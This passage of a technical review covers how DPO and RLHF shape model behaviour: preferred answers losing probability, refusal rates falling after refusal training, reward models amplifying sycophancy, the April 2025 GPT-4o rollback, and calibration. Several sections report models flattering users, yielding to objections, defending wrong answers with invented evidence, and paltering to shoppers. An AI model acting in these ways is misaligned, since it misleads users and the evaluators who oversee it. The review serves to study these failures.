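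| (2, 4) | 47% | 47% | 6% | 7.4 to 1 |
| (3, 4) | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 20 to 1 |

When DPO trains a model to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" gains the most probability. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No" also points towards agreement. The odds of "No" over "Never" still increase at every step, as the loss requires.

Real training also changes the output vectors. Razin and colleagues' theorem accounts for this and shows that the preferred token's probability rises less, or falls more, when its output vector has a large inner product with the dispreferred token's. The same happens when the output vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. The theorem describes the rate of change at a single moment and treats the embeddings as freely adjustable, so it doesn't predict the result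 of a whole training run.

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland had proposed a different cause, the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a dispreferred answer, most of the freed probability goes to whichever answer is already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports both squeezing and a fall in the probability of preferred answers in Pythia-410M, a small open model. But Razin and colleagues prove that if h stays fixed and answers are single tokens, the preferred answer never loses probability, because the upward push on it offsets the squeezing. Squeezing may contribute to displacement, but a full explanation also has to include how h changes.

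### A score for similar pairs

For longer answers, the model computes a new hidden embedding before each token. Let S⁺ be the sum of these embeddings over the preferred answer and S⁻ the sum over the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖².

The score is the dot product of S⁺ and S⁻, the vectors for the preferred and dispreferred answers, minus the dot product of S⁺ with itself. If S⁺ is (3, 0) and S⁻ is (4, 1), the score is 12 − 9 = 3. If S⁻ is (0, 4) instead, the score is 0 − 9 = −9. A higher score means a more similar pair and predicts more displacement.

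Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. A small DPO step changes log π(y⁺) in proportion to ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩, so the preferred answer becomes less likely when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². CHES is a simplified version of this comparison that needs only one pass through the data and no training.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, displacement was more severe in each higher-scoring group. Preferred answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the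 other and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

The score is biased by answer length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of the two answers were positive, so a longer dispreferred answer adds more positive terms and raises the score. A length-normalised version replaces the sums S⁺ and S⁻ with averages over the tokens of each answer.

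CHES measures each pair separately, but pairs can also affect one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared updates on single pairs with updates on 64 prompts together. One step on a single pair made the preferred answer and others of similar meaning more likely. When training used many pairs, the updates interfered with one another, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. The single-prompt results are consistent with this, because a longer run can lower the probability of an answer that one small step raises. In the invented example, the probability of No also rises by a fraction of a percentage point before it starts to fall.

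### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals as the result

The refusal experiment used unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. They always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

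| | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so the drop wasn't a side effect of making the models more helpful.

Both models refused most of the prompts before DPO, and for over 70% of prompts both sampled answers were refusals. In such a pair, "I can't help with that" might be labelled as preferred to "I won't assist with this request". As with preferring No to Never, lowering the probability of one refusal can lower the probability of the other. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite one resulting failure in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. Gemma refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government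 agency, but complied after DPO.

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals generally had higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on refusal pairs, or only on non-refusal pairs, made the preferred answers less likely and lowered the refusal rate. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause.

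These models were small by 2026 standards, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that preference training generally has this effect. The setup is still realistic, because developers often sample pairs from a model that has already had some safety training. The more reliably such a model already refuses, the more of its pairs will contain two refusals.

### Keeping the preferred answer likely

A common remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss:

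total loss = DPO loss − λ log π(y⁺),

averaged over the pairs, where λ sets the weight of the added term. In the example with three answers, the preferred answer's fall from 0.50 to 0.30 lowers the DPO loss by 0.075 but raises −log π(y⁺) by 0.51. If λ is above about 0.15, the total loss rises, so training no longer benefits from that change. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron, an Nvidia model, used a term of this kind, according to Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

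Razin and colleagues compared this remedy with two ways of changing the data:

| Remedy | Result on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Add an SFT term | Prevented the drop in refusals |
| Use clearly distinct pairs, written by a variety of models and labelled by people | Preferred answers became more likely, with no drop in refusals |
| Keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores | Raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did |

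Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Filtering therefore discarded at least 85% of the data, which may be too much when a dataset also has to teach other things. The refusal rates were measured only on unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether filtering increased over-refusal.

An SFT term can leave dispreferred answers unprotected. In a November 2026 test, Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using an SFT term with λ = 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged over the length of each answer (*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*). The preferred answers kept roughly their original probability, and over 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and dispreferred answers came from suppressing the dispreferred ones.

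| Task | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | −0.55 |
| Write a structured call to a software tool | −3.52 |
| Assign a question to one of five categories | −30 |

The categorisation task did worst in all eight training runs. It was not in the preference data, and the log-probability of its correct labels fell by 1.47 per token, leaving each token with about 23% of its former probability on average. The SFT term had no direct effect on these labels because it applies only to preferred answers in the dataset. Most pairs favoured long, detailed answers, which may have hurt a task that needs a bare label, but the extraction task was also absent from the preference data and was unharmed. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show how much damage the term prevented. The experiment also included no safety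 or refusal tasks.

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead of adding a term. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β by π(y)/π_ref(y) separately for each answer. If a preferred answer's probability halves from its original value, its β doubles, which should discourage a further fall. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the original model.

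| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers also became less likely under SquaredPO, but the drop was smaller. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its summaries were not much better than the original model's. Stopping DPO after one pass also avoided most of the damage.

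Chen and colleagues try to use similar pairs without applying the DPO loss to them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the dispreferred one's. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update direction. A change that lowers both probabilities fails the check, even if it widens the gap between them. ComPO improved results on several model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

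A remedy for displacement may not improve performance on a given task. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared variants of DPO on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPOP, which penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability, scored 53.6% and plain DPO scored 49.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each method had only five runs, so this is only weak evidence that DPOP does not help.

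Switching to reinforcement learning may not prevent the problem either, because it also trains the model to make some answers less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers sometimes lost probability or barely gained any under GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) analyses the same problem in models that use search tools. Its theorem links the effect to wrong answers whose embeddings resemble those of correct ones, much as in DPO, and to wrong answers the model already gives a low probability.

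### When DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, so the two methods should share an optimum. In May 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, published a proof that this equivalence has a condition. For every pair in the data, the reference model must satisfy

log(π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)) > −(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/β.

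If the condition fails, the reference model gives the dispreferred answer so much more probability than the preferred one that the RLHF optimum still ranks the dispreferred answer first. In the bleach and vinegar example, the left-hand side is −1.39 and the reward gap is 1. At β = 0.25, the right-hand side is −4, so the condition holds. At β = 1, the right-hand side is −1, so the condition fails and the optimum still makes the bare "No." more likely than the explained answer, which raters prefer.

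In such a case, Yang and colleagues argue, RLHF stops at a compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model, while DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers. DPO's loss can also fall for a long time while the dispreferred answer is still the more likely of the two. Its updates weaken as the gap grows, so training may stall before the preferred answer becomes more likely. This failure differs from displacement, in which the preferred answer often stays more likely than the dispreferred one while both lose probability to other outputs.

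The condition correctly identifies when the RLHF optimum ranks the preferred answer first, but whether DPO has the same optimum also depends on the labels. Suppose many raters compare the two bleach answers and 73% choose the explained one, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Over all their labels, the DPO loss is lowest at the RLHF optimum, whether β is 0.25 or 1. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so DPO has no finite optimum at either value of β. Yang and colleagues' proof of divergence relies on this fall in the loss, which also happens for pairs that meet the condition. With one label per pair, DPO can therefore depart from RLHF even when the reference model is good.

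Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7. Length may explain much of that spread, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and is usually lower for longer answers. So a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the reference model ranks answers poorly.

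Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, widens the required gap between the two answers in each pair by a margin that depends on the reference model's probabilities. To test it, they damaged the reference model by training it on rejected answers from 20 to 40% of the data. Starting from these damaged models, DPO won 15 to 17% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the new method won 24 to 28%. With an undamaged reference model, the difference was small, at 25.1% for DPO and 26.6% for the new method. The new loss still depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it does not directly prevent displacement.

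### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. A preferred answer in a dataset is one of many texts that would serve equally well. If a model becomes less likely to write "No. They give off chlorine gas" and more likely to give the same warning in other words, the user loses nothing. DPO's success in training general assistants suggests that displacement is often benign.

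The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong, so nearly any displacement does harm. Refusals have many acceptable wordings, but the lost probability can still go to harmful answers, as the SORRY-Bench results show.

Shi and colleagues looked for the point at which falling probabilities start to make a model's answers worse. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, then used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other chatbots. Making preferred answers more likely did not consistently improve the win rate, and very large gaps in probability between preferred and dispreferred answers were often associated with worse results. Slightly lower probabilities for preferred answers tended to increase diversity and helped on new prompts, while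 higher probabilities were associated with better recall of facts.

They propose two warning signs that developers can monitor during training. The first is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely next tokens, which means the output is becoming more random. The second is a fall in the entropy among those ten tokens while preferred answers are losing probability. Entropy usually rises at first, because the preferred tokens are still the most likely but by a smaller margin. If it then falls, other tokens may have overtaken them. In the example with Yes, No and Never, entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.89 as Yes catches up with No, then drops to 0.40 once Yes dominates.

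## How preference training rewards agreement and unsupported claims

Sycophancy can begin in the preference labels, whereas likelihood displacement can happen even when every label is sound. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and optimisation then makes agreeing answers more common. A model can learn to make unsupported claims in the same way, because raters like to hear them.

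### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in the public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They fitted a regression to predict which answer the human rater had chosen. It predicted the choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

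With the other features held equal, answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases were more likely to win. This was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

In a second test, the user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

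These agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so some of them were probably fooled rather than trying to please anyone.

### From raters to the reward

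Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how such a preference enters the reward. They take a prompt that contains a false belief and divide possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can train the reward model to favour one group over the other.

For each such pair, P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and the log-odds are log(P/(1 − P)). If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, the average log-odds equal the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus the mean reward of the correcting ones.

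Because the reward gap depends on log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones, and the group that wins most comparisons can still have the lower mean reward. Suppose a user who cleans the sink with bleach and vinegar every week asks an assistant to confirm that this is safe. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers offer vague reassurance, and raters prefer these to a correction 60% of the time. The remaining tenth recommend a stronger mixture, and raters prefer the correction 99% of the time. Agreeing answers therefore win 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the reassuring answers and −4.60 for the dangerous ones, so the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, which favours correction.

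The equality can fail if the raters' preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

This bias towards agreement favours whatever stance the user takes. Raters might reward support for a tax when the user supports it and opposition when the user opposes it. Even a dataset that covers both sides of every issue equally would therefore teach the reward model to favour agreement.

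Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though Shapira and colleagues have not tested this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could also change what raters reward. If stress pushed judgements in one direction for long enough, collecting more labels would not average out the effect. They offer a plan for testing this but no results.

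### From the reward to the model

Let A(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation changes the probability of agreement by

P(agree under π∗) − P(agree under π_ref) = Cov(A(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / Z.

The covariance is over answers drawn from the reference model, and Z, the constant in the formula for the optimal model, is the reference model's average of exp(r(y)/β). The result holds because the optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Its probability of agreement is therefore the reference model's average of A(y) exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference model's average of A(y) gives the covariance divided by Z.

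Since Z is positive, optimisation increases agreement exactly when agreement correlates positively with exp(r/β) in the reference model's answers. The theorem holds for any behaviour we can score in an answer, not only sycophancy.

Suppose the reference model has one agreeing answer, with probability 0.3 and reward 1.5, and one correcting answer, with probability 0.7 and reward 1.0. At β = 0.5, the exponentials of reward/β are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e² ≈ 7.4. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (20.1 − 7.4) ≈ 2.67, and Z is 0.3 × 20.1 + 0.7 × 7.4 ≈ 11.2. The probability of the agreeing answer therefore rises by 2.67/11.2 ≈ 0.24, from 0.3 to 0.54. At β = 0.1, it rises to over 0.98.

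The product 0.3 × 0.7 would be close to zero if the reference model almost always gave the correction. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is nearly immune to the effect, but their formula supports this only when optimisation is fairly weak. If the reference model agreed 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise this to 2.7% at β = 0.5, but to 60% under the stronger optimisation at β = 0.1.

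When each group contains many answers, the direction of change depends on which group has the higher average of exp(r/β). When optimisation is weak (large β), this amounts to comparing mean rewards. As β falls, the highest-scoring answers in each group count for more, which can reverse the direction.

In the example with the stronger mixture, optimisation increases agreement even though agreeing answers have the lower mean reward. At β = 0.1, the dangerous recommendations almost disappear, but the odds of a vague reassurance over a correction grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference model agreed half the time, the optimal model would agree 98% of the time. The raters' strong objections would reduce overall agreement only at a β above about 10, which is far weaker optimisation than usual. At ordinary settings, those objections remove the agreeing answers that raters strongly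 disliked, while milder ones become more common. The same effect can favour the truth when a few corrections score far above every agreeing answer, because strong optimisation selects those corrections even if the average correction scores poorly.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. Their prompts were factual questions with either a hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a follow-up that challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers with a system instruction to support the user and 64 correcting answers with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

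Agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections had the higher mean reward on most prompts, and the theorem predicts that weak optimisation would make the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

To test the effect of optimisation, they used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as predicted. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but the result does show that the preference carries over to answers from a different model without the special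 instructions. Separately, a Llama 3 model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the two instructions produced answers that differed in style as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the encouraging tone of the agreeing answers might raise their reward more than the agreement does. Second, the user suggests the correct answer in some of their prompts. If the figure includes those, it overstates how often the reward favours a false belief.

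The theorem can also explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects on sycophancy. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Claude 2 itself became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat mistakes about a poem's author and to praise a text because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

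### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, one remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with two answers at β = 0.5, λ is 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. This cancels the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the reference model does, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what else the reward teaches.

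The penalty only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so any already in the reference model remains. Calculating λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. This value holds agreement steady on average, but agreement could still rise on some prompts.

The method also has to detect agreement, which can be implicit, and identify which beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would discourage a model from confirming correct beliefs, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. This result supports the general approach, but nobody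 has shown in a full training run that the minimal penalty preserves more of the model's usefulness than a cruder one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

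OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The amplification formula shows how changes that are harmless individually could have this effect together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original reward is 0.10 higher for correction than for agreement, and that each of two changes raises the reward for agreement by 0.06. With either change alone, the reward is still 0.04 higher for correction, and optimisation at β = 0.01 divides the odds of agreement by about 55. With both changes, the reward is 0.02 higher for agreement, and optimisation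 at the same β multiplies those odds by about 7. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the other results. Users' approval was weak evidence because training had already used the same kind of approval as a reward. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

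This account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode is consistent with the theory but does not establish the cause.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Sycophancy figures from different studies are hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticised researchers for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Two studies from 2026 avoid part of the problem by applying one test at several stages of the same model's training.

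In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answer in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

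| Training | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12% |
| SFT, then DPO on the full preference data | 32% |
| SFT, then DPO on pairs with Qwen3 32B preferred over Qwen3 0.6B | 35% |
| SFT, then DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The rate stayed about the same during the final reinforcement learning stage. The increase in the third row can be explained without raters preferring agreement, because the developers labelled those pairs according to which model wrote each answer. The data also contained no clear examples of giving in. Only 4% of it was conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, none of which rewarded false agreement.

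Blank and colleagues explain the effect through DPO's implicit reward. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)),

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. Any habit that is more common in the first model earns a positive reward, whether or not the developers wanted to teach it. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. As a rough approximation, giving in therefore carries a reward of log 22.5, or 3.1, and reversing the labels makes it −3.1.

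The log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation across 15 further DPO runs with different pairs of models. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the ratio partly reflects the difference in size. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a detection method linked to sycophancy made little difference, so cleaning the data may not be enough.

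DPO can raise or lower sycophancy. Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model choose between answers from many models, and the official DPO stage using this data lowered sycophancy slightly. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, sycophancy rose to more than double its level after SFT.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found the same contrast between models. OLMo 2 gave in to a simple objection more often after each training stage that followed the base model, whereas Tülu 3 did so most often after SFT and less often after DPO. Across 13 versions of 7 to 8 billion parameter models, they also found that two behaviours commonly called sycophancy have different origins.

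The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Yao and colleagues measured how much the claim reduced the model's lead for its own answer, in log-odds. The model changes its answer only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. For example, a base model with a lead of 2 changes its answer if the claim reduces that lead by 2.5. A trained model with a lead of 6 keeps its answer even if the claim reduces that lead by 4, so it looks more independent although the claim affected it more.

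Every base model already showed this deference and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. In 196 of 200 comparisons between kinds of claim, the base model and its finished version ranked the two claims in the same order. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement, so some of the effect was not deference.

The second behaviour, giving up a correct answer after the user objects, mostly appeared after the base stage. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their answers. The finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. They changed their answers even more often when the user named an alternative. The finished models followed "I think the answer is X" 12 to 52% of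 the time when it came with the question, and 61 to 100% of the time when it came as a reply to their answer. For several of them, how firmly they had held the original answer made almost no difference, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

All these results come from small open models and mostly from multiple-choice questions, so they cannot show how often the strongest commercial systems of 2026 give in. Yao and colleagues also recorded only the letter the model chose, without letting it reason first.

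### Winning approval for wrong answers

A model can also win a rater's approval by making a wrong answer look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a passage, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes for each program. After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

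The evaluators also accepted more wrong answers. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after training with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% after training with one built on general chat preferences. Wen and colleagues reported that the trained models defended wrong choices with selected or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests.

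These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and the reward unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original conclusion. The figures above therefore can't be taken as typical of RLHF. The programming experiment was already a poor model of RLHF because it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests and used no human preferences.

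### Claims the model has no grounds for

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, ask whether RLHF makes a model less concerned with what is true. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares the model's belief p that a statement is true, between 0 and 1, with its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

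Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|.

The index is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and 1 when the two are unrelated. This example applies it to four statements, to which the model assigns belief probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Claims about the four statements | Index |
|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | 0.01 |
| True, false, false, true | 1.00 |
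| True, true, true, false | 0.35 |

The second row describes a consistent liar, whose claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do, but with a correlation of the opposite sign. In the last row, the model still claims the statements it rates most likely, but it now also says "true" for less likely ones. A rise in the index can therefore reflect either indifference or a bias towards positive claims.

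The main experiment simulated a shop. A user asked an assistant for a product with a certain feature, but could see only the prices. The assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it did not, or showed neither. Liang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, and used a judge model to record what the assistant claimed.

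| The assistant's data | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the feature was unknown, the share of answers that expressed uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval: 0.216 to 0.355). Meanwhile, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

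Users who trusted the assistant made worse purchases. The most harmful tactic after RLHF was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The user losses associated with it nearly doubled. However, people who labelled such tactics in a separate check hardly agreed, so the counts of paltering are less reliable than those of plainly false claims. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF increased paltering and three other misleading tactics by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shopping scenarios.

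The two rows with misleading claims show different failures. When the data was missing, a positive claim might have been true, but the assistant had no grounds for it and honesty called for abstention. When the data showed that the feature was absent, the claim contradicted information in the assistant's own prompt. RLHF could have caused this by making the model worse at understanding that information. To check, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features and took the probability of its answer as its belief. RLHF had made the model much more likely to claim features that it rated as unlikely by this measure. They conclude that RLHF reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

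That supports the view that the model lost honesty rather than knowledge, but the measure of belief, its answers to multiple-choice questions, is itself a model output. RLHF trained the model's replies to customers and not these answers, so the two could have become inconsistent without the model representing its sales claims as false when it made them. Showing that it did represent them as false would require evidence from its internal activity during the conversation.

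## Confidence, guessing and admitting ignorance

A shopping assistant with no data on a product's feature should admit that it doesn't know. To do this reliably, a model needs confidence estimates that match how often it is right. Preference training usually makes these estimates less accurate, because it concentrates probability on favoured answers whether or not they are correct. Most tests also discourage admitting ignorance, because they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In one experiment, a reward that scored the two differently cut wrong answers by more than half.

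### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. This invented example has 100 answers:

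| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.10 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.14. The model is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the others, and the absolute values stop these errors from cancelling out.

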